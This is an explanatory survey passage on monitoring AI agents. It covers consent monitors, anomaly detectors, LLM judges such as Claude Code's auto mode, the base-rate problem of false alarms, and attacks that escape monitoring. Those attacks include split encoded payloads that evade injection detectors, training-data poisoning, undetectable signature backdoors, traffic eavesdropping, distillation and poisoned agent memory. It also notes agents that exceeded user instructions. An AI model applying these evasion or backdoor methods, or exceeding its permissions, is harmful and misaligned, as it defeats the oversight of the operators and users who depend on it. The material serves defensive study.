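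A monitor often needs information about earlier events to evaluate a tool call. For example, sending a customer a marketing email is acceptable if the customer agreed to marketing, but that agreement is a separate event. Kahani and colleagues built C-Trace, a monitor that checks each new event against the run so far. It enforces four requirements of the EU's data protection law: consent before use, no use for undeclared purposes, no unnecessary data, and no disclosure of a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion. All four are safety properties in Schneider's sense, because a breach is detectable as soon as the offending event arrives.

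C-Trace first labels each event with the types of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. Suppose a customer claims to have agreed yesterday to marketing, and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace looks for a consent event, which only the application's own consent system can create. If it finds none, it blocks the email. In other cases it can remove unnecessary data from a tool call and check the call again.

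To measure how many attacks succeeded, Kahani and colleagues wrote a separate program, a *success oracle*, that checks the events C-Trace let through for the forbidden behaviour. The oracle is only partly independent of C-Trace, because it doesn't use the monitor's rules but does rely on the same trace and policy. As a further check, the team had a language model judge 251 violations using the text of the law. Its judgments matched the oracle's on 88% of them overall, but on only 71% of those involving consent, where the law leaves more room for interpretation.

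C-Trace was tested on assistants for shopping, air travel, medicine and banking, all configured to carry out every request. In some tests without a monitor, attempts to bypass consent succeeded in every dialogue. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, let nearly all of these attempts through because it keeps no record of who has consented. C-Trace stopped every violation in 1,600 attack dialogues and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless ones. It typically added about two millionths of a second per event.

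Those perfect scores depend on perfect labels, so they show that the rules are correct but don't measure how the monitor would perform in use. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the data labels, up to 12% of the attacks that would have succeeded without a monitor got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, up to 16% of harmless conversations raised an alarm. With half the labels affected, these figures rose to 60% and 54%. A company that uses such a monitor therefore needs to test the labelling software on its own conversations.

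A policy can also forbid a pattern that is common in ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports further results for the detector that flagged agents for reading from memory and then sending a message. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, it raised false alarms on 76% to 100% of harmless sessions because these models look up facts before they write. A company may therefore change its detector's false positive rate just by changing the model behind its assistant.

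### Learned baselines of normal behaviour

A company can fit a statistical model to records of harmless runs instead of writing a policy, and raise an alarm when a new run looks unusual. Axelsson calls this *anomaly detection*. The detector scores how unusual a run is, using features such as the order and number of its actions. Catching Hirschberg's sequence-detectable attacks requires a detector like this.

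Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has described in advance. However, unusual work is often harmless, so it also raises false alarms, and an attacker who proceeds gradually can train the detector to treat malicious activity as normal.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested a baseline detector trained only on harmless runs against an attack on a group of agents. Each agent writes a report containing one piece of a harmful program, and the last agent joins the pieces and runs the program. The detector examines the joined reports, mainly for signs of program code.

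Hu and Wang measure detectors using *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The learned baseline caught only 6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 36% at a rate of 10%, despite an AUROC of 0.874. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of a company's legitimate work, so a detector can score well and still be of little use at a false positive rate the company can tolerate.

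The baseline's performance also depended on the harmless runs containing little code. When Hu and Wang compared attacks with realistic harmless code, the AUROC fell to 0.090, so the detector ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the attacks about nine times out of ten.

### Attacks split into ordinary-looking pieces

Hu and Wang also used split attacks to test a prompt-injection detector that comes with AgentDojo and checks one tool response at a time. When the pieces still contained suspicious wording, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When each piece looked like an ordinary tool response, the AUROC fell to about 0.50.

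Joining the pieces into one longer text did not help, but a monitor that checked whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object had an AUROC of 1.000. Under the total variation distance bound, a stronger classifier that examined one piece at a time could not have closed this gap if the pieces truly matched harmless traffic.

Even if one detector has an AUROC near 0.5, a different detector might still distinguish the pieces from harmless traffic. In one of Hu and Wang's tests, a statistical detector did no better than chance on single pieces, but a simple check for program code separated them perfectly from harmless text.

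Hu and Wang tested whether a monitor could stop split attacks by building a gate that decodes the joined pieces before the last agent runs them. The gate blocked all 50 attacks on each of four models. Without it, the attacks succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But Hu and Wang built the gate with knowledge of the family of encodings the attacker used, which a real defender would not have, so the result is an upper bound on what such a gate could achieve.

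Monitors without that information did much worse on one of the models. A monitor that received all the pieces but could not decode them blocked none of the 50 attacks. A monitor that used a language model to try to reconstruct the hidden program blocked 6, and AgentDojo's detector blocked 10 when it received the whole trace.

A monitor could score well on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records for testing whether monitors recognise unsafe behaviour, without detecting anything dangerous. Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only the length of the records reached an AUROC of 0.940. When they matched the lengths of attacks and harmless records, the classifier did no better than chance.

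### Language models that judge actions

A language model used as a monitor receives the proposed action, usually with the user's request and part of the trace, and returns a verdict. It can judge the action by its likely effect, so it is harder to evade by rewording a command. Liu tested two small, older models as judges of tool responses. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of injections in the agent tasks, fewer than the best of the trained classifiers.

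Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a more capable judge. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how fixed rules first approve edits inside the user's project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. A language model then quickly decides whether to allow each remaining action, and is told to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, this time reasoning step by step.

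The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the judge to approve a dangerous action. It also withholds the tools' responses, because they might contain an injection. A separate detector scans those responses and warns the agent about suspicious text.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
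|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also loses some detections. The false positive rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the data theft figures come from 1,000 generated attempts. The middle column is less relevant to attacks because it covers 52 cases in which the agent exceeded the user's instructions without an attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

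A system that scores well on a fixed set of tests may still be vulnerable to other attacks. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a commissioned evaluation of Claude Opus 5 in auto mode found no successful injection in 72 scenarios, but an outside researcher's attack, which was not one of those scenarios, worked in three or four of five runs.

### A cheap gate in front of the judge

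Asking a model about every action is expensive, so *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses fixed rules to select which actions a model reviews. Some rules check the proposed action alone, while others check for sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, the software holds the action while Claude Sonnet 5.5 examines it and the recent trace. The software stops the agent after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones.

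Zhang and colleagues did not write the final rules by hand. A language model revised the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. They kept a revision only if it improved this score:

> true positive rate − false positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ original token cost).

Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and they determine the price of using it. The test set had 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks. Of these, 81 were unsafe, some because of malicious requests and some because of carelessness.

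| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Judgements per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before revision | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after revision | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised gate used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false positive rate, but detection fell by about nine percentage points. Zhang and colleagues examined ten unsafe runs that only the full audit had detected. In five, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the record identified only by an element number, so no rule could be used to determine what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the judge examined the relevant actions but was too lenient.

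Two results make the gate look less dependable. In 14 of its 59 detections, the model provider's safety filter refused to process the trace, and Zhang and colleagues counted the refusal as an alarm. Without those refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. On a separate set of runs, the revised gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs, up from 12.1% before the revision. A company would need to measure the false positive rate on its own agents' work before relying on the 5.9%.

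### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false positive rate of 1% can bury the real alarms. Suppose a large company's agents take one million actions a day, and 100 of these are attacks. Its monitor detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions:

> true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
>
> false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
>
> share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

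If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than 800 hours of work a day to find 95 attacks.

Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in 2000. People often overlook how rare an event is when they interpret a test for it, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would need to reduce the monitor's false positive rate to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless actions.

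Hu and Wang point out that the share of harmless runs with a false alarm grows with the number of steps checked. If each step independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 63% of harmless runs with 100 steps will have at least one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Liu's tests, one false alarm ends the whole task. In Claude Code, the judge's refusal goes back to the agent, which can try a safer approach. The agent stops for a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, a million harmless actions would produce about 4,000 refusals, but most would lead the agent to try again without involving a person. The limit on refusals matters because an agent controlled by an attacker could also use those extra attempts.

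A person who has to review every alarm may stop paying attention. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous actions when approving an agent's requests. In each of 1,053 sessions, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison between testers and its own product, but the testers' decline during a session does not depend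 on that comparison.

### Clean, violated or not observed

A monitor that can only report "alarm" or "no alarm" will report "no alarm" for unrecorded events as well as harmless ones. It needs three verdicts: *clean*, *violated* and *not observed*.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a way to tell these apart. For every event that a policy requires, the monitor checks whether a record matches the requirement and whether the sensors that should have recorded the event were working at the time. The result of either check can be "unknown".

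Suppose the invoice company requires a manager to approve each large payment before it goes out. Brömme's scheme would give these results:

| What the records contain | Were the sensors working? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A valid approval before the payment | Yes | Observed |
| An approval dated after the payment | Yes | Violated |
| No approval | Yes | Unobserved |
| No approval | No, or unclear | Unknown |

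"Observed" corresponds to a clean verdict on this requirement, and "Unknown" corresponds to "not observed". Brömme uses "Unobserved" differently, for cases where the sensors worked but recorded no approval. The company should investigate such a payment, but the missing record does not prove that nobody approved it, since the manager may have agreed by phone.

Brömme also calculates the share of required events that the monitor has observed, counting events with an unknown result in the total. If ten payments needed approval, and the log shows seven approvals but was down for the other three, the share is 70%. Leaving out the three unknown cases would give a misleading 100%.

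When a result is unknown, the company again has to choose between failing open and failing closed, and it could decide by the size of the payment. It could hold a large payment until somebody finds the approval, and let a small one through and check it later.

This scheme depends on the company knowing when its sensors have failed. The gaps that Datadog found would have caused a mistake, because the company would have assumed that the log was complete. The scheme also doesn't help when an attack and a legitimate event look the same in the log. If a forged letter persuades the manager to approve a payment to a new account, the log contains a valid approval and the result is "Observed". The result would also be "Observed" if an attacker had tampered with the model before the company installed it, as long as every required approval was in place.

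## Attacks that happen before or outside the monitored run

The invoice assistant's log starts on the day the company switches it on and covers only machines the company controls. An attacker can act before that day by planting something in the model or its settings. An attacker can also act elsewhere, by listening to the network or running a copy of the model on other hardware. Both kinds of attack are absent from the log, and adding sensors to the assistant would not record them.

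### From a poisoned web page to a payment

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples to make it an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can teach the model a backdoor by slipping documents into either set, which is called *data poisoning*.

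Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model pay a certain account whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. The table shows the steps from planting the backdoor to using it.

| Step | What a monitor on the assistant could record |
|---|---|
| The attacker publishes poisoned pages on the web | Nothing |
| The developer collects the pages and trains the model | Nothing |
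| The developer tests the model without the phrase | Nothing |
| The company installs the model and processes ordinary invoices | Ordinary lookups and payments |
| An invoice arrives with the phrase in it | A document with an unremarkable phrase |
| The model requests a payment to the attacker's account | The amount and the account number |

A classifier that looks for prompt injections is unlikely to flag the phrase, because the phrase gets its meaning from the model's training and doesn't have to contain an instruction. The payment request is the first event that a monitor could recognise as wrong.

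Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor earlier. If the phrase occurs by chance in one invoice in a million, a test on 10,000 invoices has about a 1% chance of including it.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to express poisoning as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. That share is 260 million tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of typical length for such an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison a model of that size.

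Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, repeating runs and varying the amount of clean text. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

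The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked equally well on both. A larger model trains on more clean text, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. A bigger training set therefore offers no protection, and it gives attackers more places to insert documents.

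The same pattern held in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, and its scores on standard capability tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and refusals would have missed the backdoor.

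These results do not yet show that 250 web pages could corrupt the invoice assistant. The pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and an attack that redirects payments may need more examples. The models were also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning used for commercial models. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

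Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is inconclusive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but its backdoors did not come from pretraining. The developer has an advantage over the attacker because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can search the data and the trained model afterwards.

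### A backdoor that no test by queries can find

An attacker who controls the model itself can hide a backdoor much better than one who controls only some of its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model that contains a backdoor. It then sells applicants a service that changes a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

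A crude version of this mechanism would check the last digits for a password. Testers would be unlikely to guess the password. But *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who could read the model's code would find the password and could use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a *digital signature* instead. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, forging a signature would take an impractical amount of computation. The firm adds a routine to the original model *h* that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature:

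> backdoored model(*x*) = the opposite of *h*(*x*) if the signature in *x* is valid, and *h*(*x*) otherwise.

Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which is infeasible even for a tester who has both models and can query them freely. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original on any realistic test. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, because old signatures do not help to forge signatures on new messages.

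The firm needs only the finished model for this, not the training data, so the same method would also work for someone who tampers with a model file on its way from an honest developer to the invoice company. The company could detect the tampering by checking the file against the developer's signature or hash, but that check would not help if the developer had planted the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

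The signature result protects the backdoor from *black-box* testing, where the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A *white-box* inspector has the complete model and might notice the routine that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues address this case with a second construction for a simpler learning method called random Fourier features.

This method draws a large set of random numbers, which determine which features of the input the model responds to, and then fits the rest of the model to the training data. The attacker uses the right data and follows the method, except that they draw the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. An inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers cannot efficiently distinguish the result from an honest model unless they can also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser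 and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, using a different hardness assumption.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box concealment to deep networks, if the developer *obfuscates* the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program to be very hard to understand while still doing the same thing at a similar speed. A developer might have honest reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. Since an obfuscated model without a backdoor would also be unreadable, an inspector could not tell whether a model contained one.

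The loan backdoor hides its key in the last digits of a number. Words have no equivalent of these digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

| Method | What the attacker must control | What a defender can examine without finding the backdoor | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents (Souly and colleagues) | About 250 training documents | No proof of concealment | Experiments up to 13 billion parameters |
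| Digital signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The finished model | Answers to any queries | Secure digital signatures |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers used in training | Weights, training data and random numbers | Hard lattice problems |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model before its release | Architecture and weights | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation |

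The table contains no attack that is both easy to mount and proven impossible to find. An attacker who can only publish web pages does not control the finished model or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would usually fail their standard for white-box undetectability, because statistical methods for finding such poisoning already exist. The proofs do not cover the weights of an ordinary, unobfuscated language model, so searching those weights for backdoors could still succeed. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to later work.

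A company could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but Goldwasser and colleagues identify a weakness in each of the three methods they discuss. The training firm could prove that it ran the agreed procedure, but this requires much more computation, and the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. It also doesn't help when the firm supplies the expertise as well as the computers. The company could train the delivered model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. Or it could add random noise to each input to disrupt small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

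### What a monitor can still see after the trigger

In these theorems, "undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The harm may still be visible when somebody uses the backdoor. If the trigger phrase makes the invoice assistant request a payment to an account not in the supplier register, a rule against such payments will block it. The rule will also block such a payment if the cause is a prompt injection or a mistake.

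Whether a monitor can detect a backdoor in use depends on what the backdoor makes the model output. Gibberish or a sudden switch to German is easy to notice. But the bank's model also outputs "approve" for many honest applicants, and the loss appears only when borrowers fail to repay. The monitor has no record of the backdoor being planted, because that happened before the monitored run, and it may be unable to distinguish the backdoor's use from an ordinary approval.

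A log of past inputs can also help once the attacker has used the backdoor, because it will contain an input with the trigger. Testers cannot find such an input by searching. If the company has a clean copy of the model, it can run the logged input on both versions and compare the answers. The company first needs a reason to suspect that input, such as a payment that a supplier never received.

Excessive permissions can also go unused until an attack exploits them, though nobody has to hide them. Suppose the administrator who set up the assistant let it edit the supplier register, which its job never requires. For a year, no run uses that permission. Then an instruction hidden in an invoice makes the assistant change a supplier's account number. The edit is the first event connected with the excessive permission, and a monitor that checks actions against permissions would allow it because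 the configuration does. A monitor that compares actions with the assistant's usual behaviour might flag the edit, since the assistant has never edited the register before, but a narrower permission would have prevented it.

### Listening to encrypted traffic

Some attackers only observe the system from outside. Chatbot providers usually send an answer over the internet in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is the size of the original plus a constant. An eavesdropper can record those sizes and the time between pieces.

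In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this information to identify the topic of a conversation. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 wordings, each repeated 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic on their own machines, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

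Each classifier's score was the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are real) against the true positive rate, where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant model.

Like the security team in Axelsson's argument about false alarms, the eavesdropper is looking for rare events. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could flag 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

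That projection goes further than the data allow. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated conversations had raised a false alarm, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, compared with an expected 0.2 correct ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections. But an eavesdropper could probably improve the results by collecting more training data or watching one person over many conversations.

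The operator's log contains the same entries whether or not somebody is listening to the traffic, so a monitor that relies on this log can do no better than guess. McDonald and Bar Or found the weakness by attacking their own traffic, and providers cannot tell from their logs whether anyone else had exploited it before.

Other attacks that exploit the same kind of leak do leave events to monitor. *InputSnatch* (2024) describes an attacker who sends queries and times the answers from a service that reuses stored work between users. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent similar text. The provider can log the queries, but they appear under the attacker's account, not the victim's.

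Since providers cannot detect an eavesdropper, they have to reduce what the traffic reveals. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of doing this on GPT-4o mini:

| Change to the traffic | Classifier score before | Classifier score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Add fake pieces at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

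These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Adding fake pieces does not slow the answer, but it doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October, while some others declined or did not reply.

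### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a model without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The operator then has millions of logged events, but most of them look like ordinary use.

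Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
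| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average, and an attacker's request for careful data analysis looks much like any other user's. According to Anthropic, the campaigns became recognisable when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in synchronised patterns.

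An invented example shows how much pooling can help. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 1% of a distiller's prompts fit a suspicious template, and every account sends 100 prompts. An alarm on any account with at least one match would catch 63% of the distiller's accounts, but it would also flag almost 10% of honest ones. If the operator could group 1,000 accounts that belong together, an honest group would produce about 100 matches, give or take a few dozen, and the distiller's group would produce about 1,000, so a threshold of 500 matches per group would almost always separate the two.

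Knowing which accounts belong together is the hard part. The companies bought access through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of the campaign's traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

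A distiller can also spread the work across several providers, so that no single provider has the full pattern. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies (the three above plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) and dates their activity back to at least late 2024. The agencies advise providers to compare records with one another and with cloud platforms and resellers, and suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

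The public evidence for these attributions is limited. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported. The agencies' advisory contains at least one dating error. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

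Some distillers have used material that is even harder to recognise. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a later Anthropic report, which includes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. Some companies secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so the requests were genuine questions from real users. Others bought transcripts of Claude conversations from resellers. In that case, Anthropic's log may hold only a genuine customer's conversation, and the copying happens later on someone else's computers.

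OpenAI checks for behaviour that is more useful for training a model than for everyday tasks. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI's software and human reviewers look for users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation to obtain the reasoning its models normally hide. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July.

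Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic would have difficulty confirming this figure, because it can count only the distillation it recognises. If some distillers switched to traffic that looks more ordinary, the measured amount would fall further than the real amount.

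The defences also affect honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers and notes that customers may have to pay for blocked requests. If that rate applies to each request, the classifiers could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

### Running stolen weights elsewhere

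A thief who copies a model's weights may leave evidence during the theft, such as an unusual file read or a large transfer out of the developer's network. Once the thief runs the copy on other hardware, its use produces no events on the developer's systems, and the developer cannot filter prompts, close accounts or read logs. The same is true of a distilled model that runs on the distiller's own computers, and Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

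A copy can also help an attacker prepare an attack on the original system. If the invoice assistant runs on a model whose weights are public, the attacker doesn't need to steal them. The attacker can try many versions of a malicious invoice on the copy and send the company only the one that works. The company's log would then contain a single attack, without the failed attempts that might have given an early warning. Attackers can test attacks against some detectors in the same way, since anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, one of the classifiers Liu tested. However, an invoice that works on the copy may still fail against the company's assistant, because the copy lacks the company's instructions, tools and supplier notes.

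## Poisoned agent memory: a planted instruction and a delayed effect

Memory poisoning is harder to classify than eavesdropping or running stolen weights elsewhere, neither of which leaves anything in the operator's log. The attacker gets false content into an agent's stored notes and the harm follows on a later day, but both usually happen during runs the operator can monitor. Hirschberg counts slow conditioning of an agent's memory among the attacks with nothing to observe at the moment of compromise. Whether that is true depends on how the agent reads and writes its memory, and on what the operator logs.

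### One false note, from a PDF to a payment

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A document about a new supplier describes a temporary payment arrangement that ends on June 30. An agent reads it on May 30 and saves the payment details without the end date. On July 13, the agent uses those details to pay an invoice into an obsolete account.

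An attacker could do something similar by sending the invoice company a PDF that seems to come from a supplier and gives a new account for all future payments. The assistant saves this instruction in its memory file. When a genuine invoice arrives six weeks later, the assistant checks its notes and the money goes to the attacker.

| Step | Is there an event? | Does the log record it? | Does it look unusual? |
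|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the PDF | Yes | Usually | Only if a detector recognises the text as an injection |
| The assistant writes the note | Yes | Only if it uses a logged tool or a sensor watches the file | Rarely, because it saves notes on suppliers every day |
| The note sits in the file for six weeks | No | There is nothing to record | Not in the log, though a comparison with an older copy of the file would show a new note |
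| The note enters the prompt | Yes | Only if the assistant calls a logged tool, or the surrounding software logs its own lookups | No, because the assistant consults its notes for every invoice |
| The assistant pays the new account | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the monitor can compare the account with the supplier register |

Only the storage step has no event, and the compromise happens before it, when the assistant writes the note on the company's own machine during a monitored run. That write is an event, but it goes unlogged if nothing records changes to the file. If the log does include it, it is indistinguishable from dozens of legitimate notes that read the same way.

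### An accepted write and a stored rule

The assistant saves the attacker's text partly because of how language models process input. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. When the input mixes several sources, the model also cannot reliably determine which text came from which source. A sentence in a PDF can therefore act as a command to save something, and the resulting note may look as trustworthy as one from the company.

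Chen and colleagues measured how often such content persists and causes harm. They wrote 310 two-session cases from office work, daily life, programming and science. In the first session, malicious content reaches an agent during an ordinary task. In the second, a user makes a harmless request to which the stored content is relevant. They ran every case on 24 configurations, which combined two agent frameworks (the software that runs the model and assembles its prompts), four memory systems and three models.

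One check on the write searches the log for a write or update that the memory system accepted. The other compares copies of the memory from before and after the session, and a language model decides whether the new or changed entries, taken together, express the malicious rule. This second check does not count the text of the write call as evidence.

The two checks can give different results because an agent may save only a harmless part of what it read, or fragments that don't together form the rule. The stored version can also be more dangerous than the document, for example if the agent omits the end date of a temporary arrangement. An analyst who sees "write successful" in the log still has to read the memory to learn what it contains.

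| What happened | Share of all cases |
|---|---:|
| The memory system accepted a write | 91.1% |
| The memory contained the malicious rule | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieved the rule during the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on the rule | 53.7% |
| The full chain ended in the intended harm | 50.3% |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues required evidence from outside the agent, such as a server's record of a disclosure, and did not accept the agent's own statement that it had done something. The figure is a share of all cases. As a share of the cases where poisoning succeeded, it would be 59.6%.

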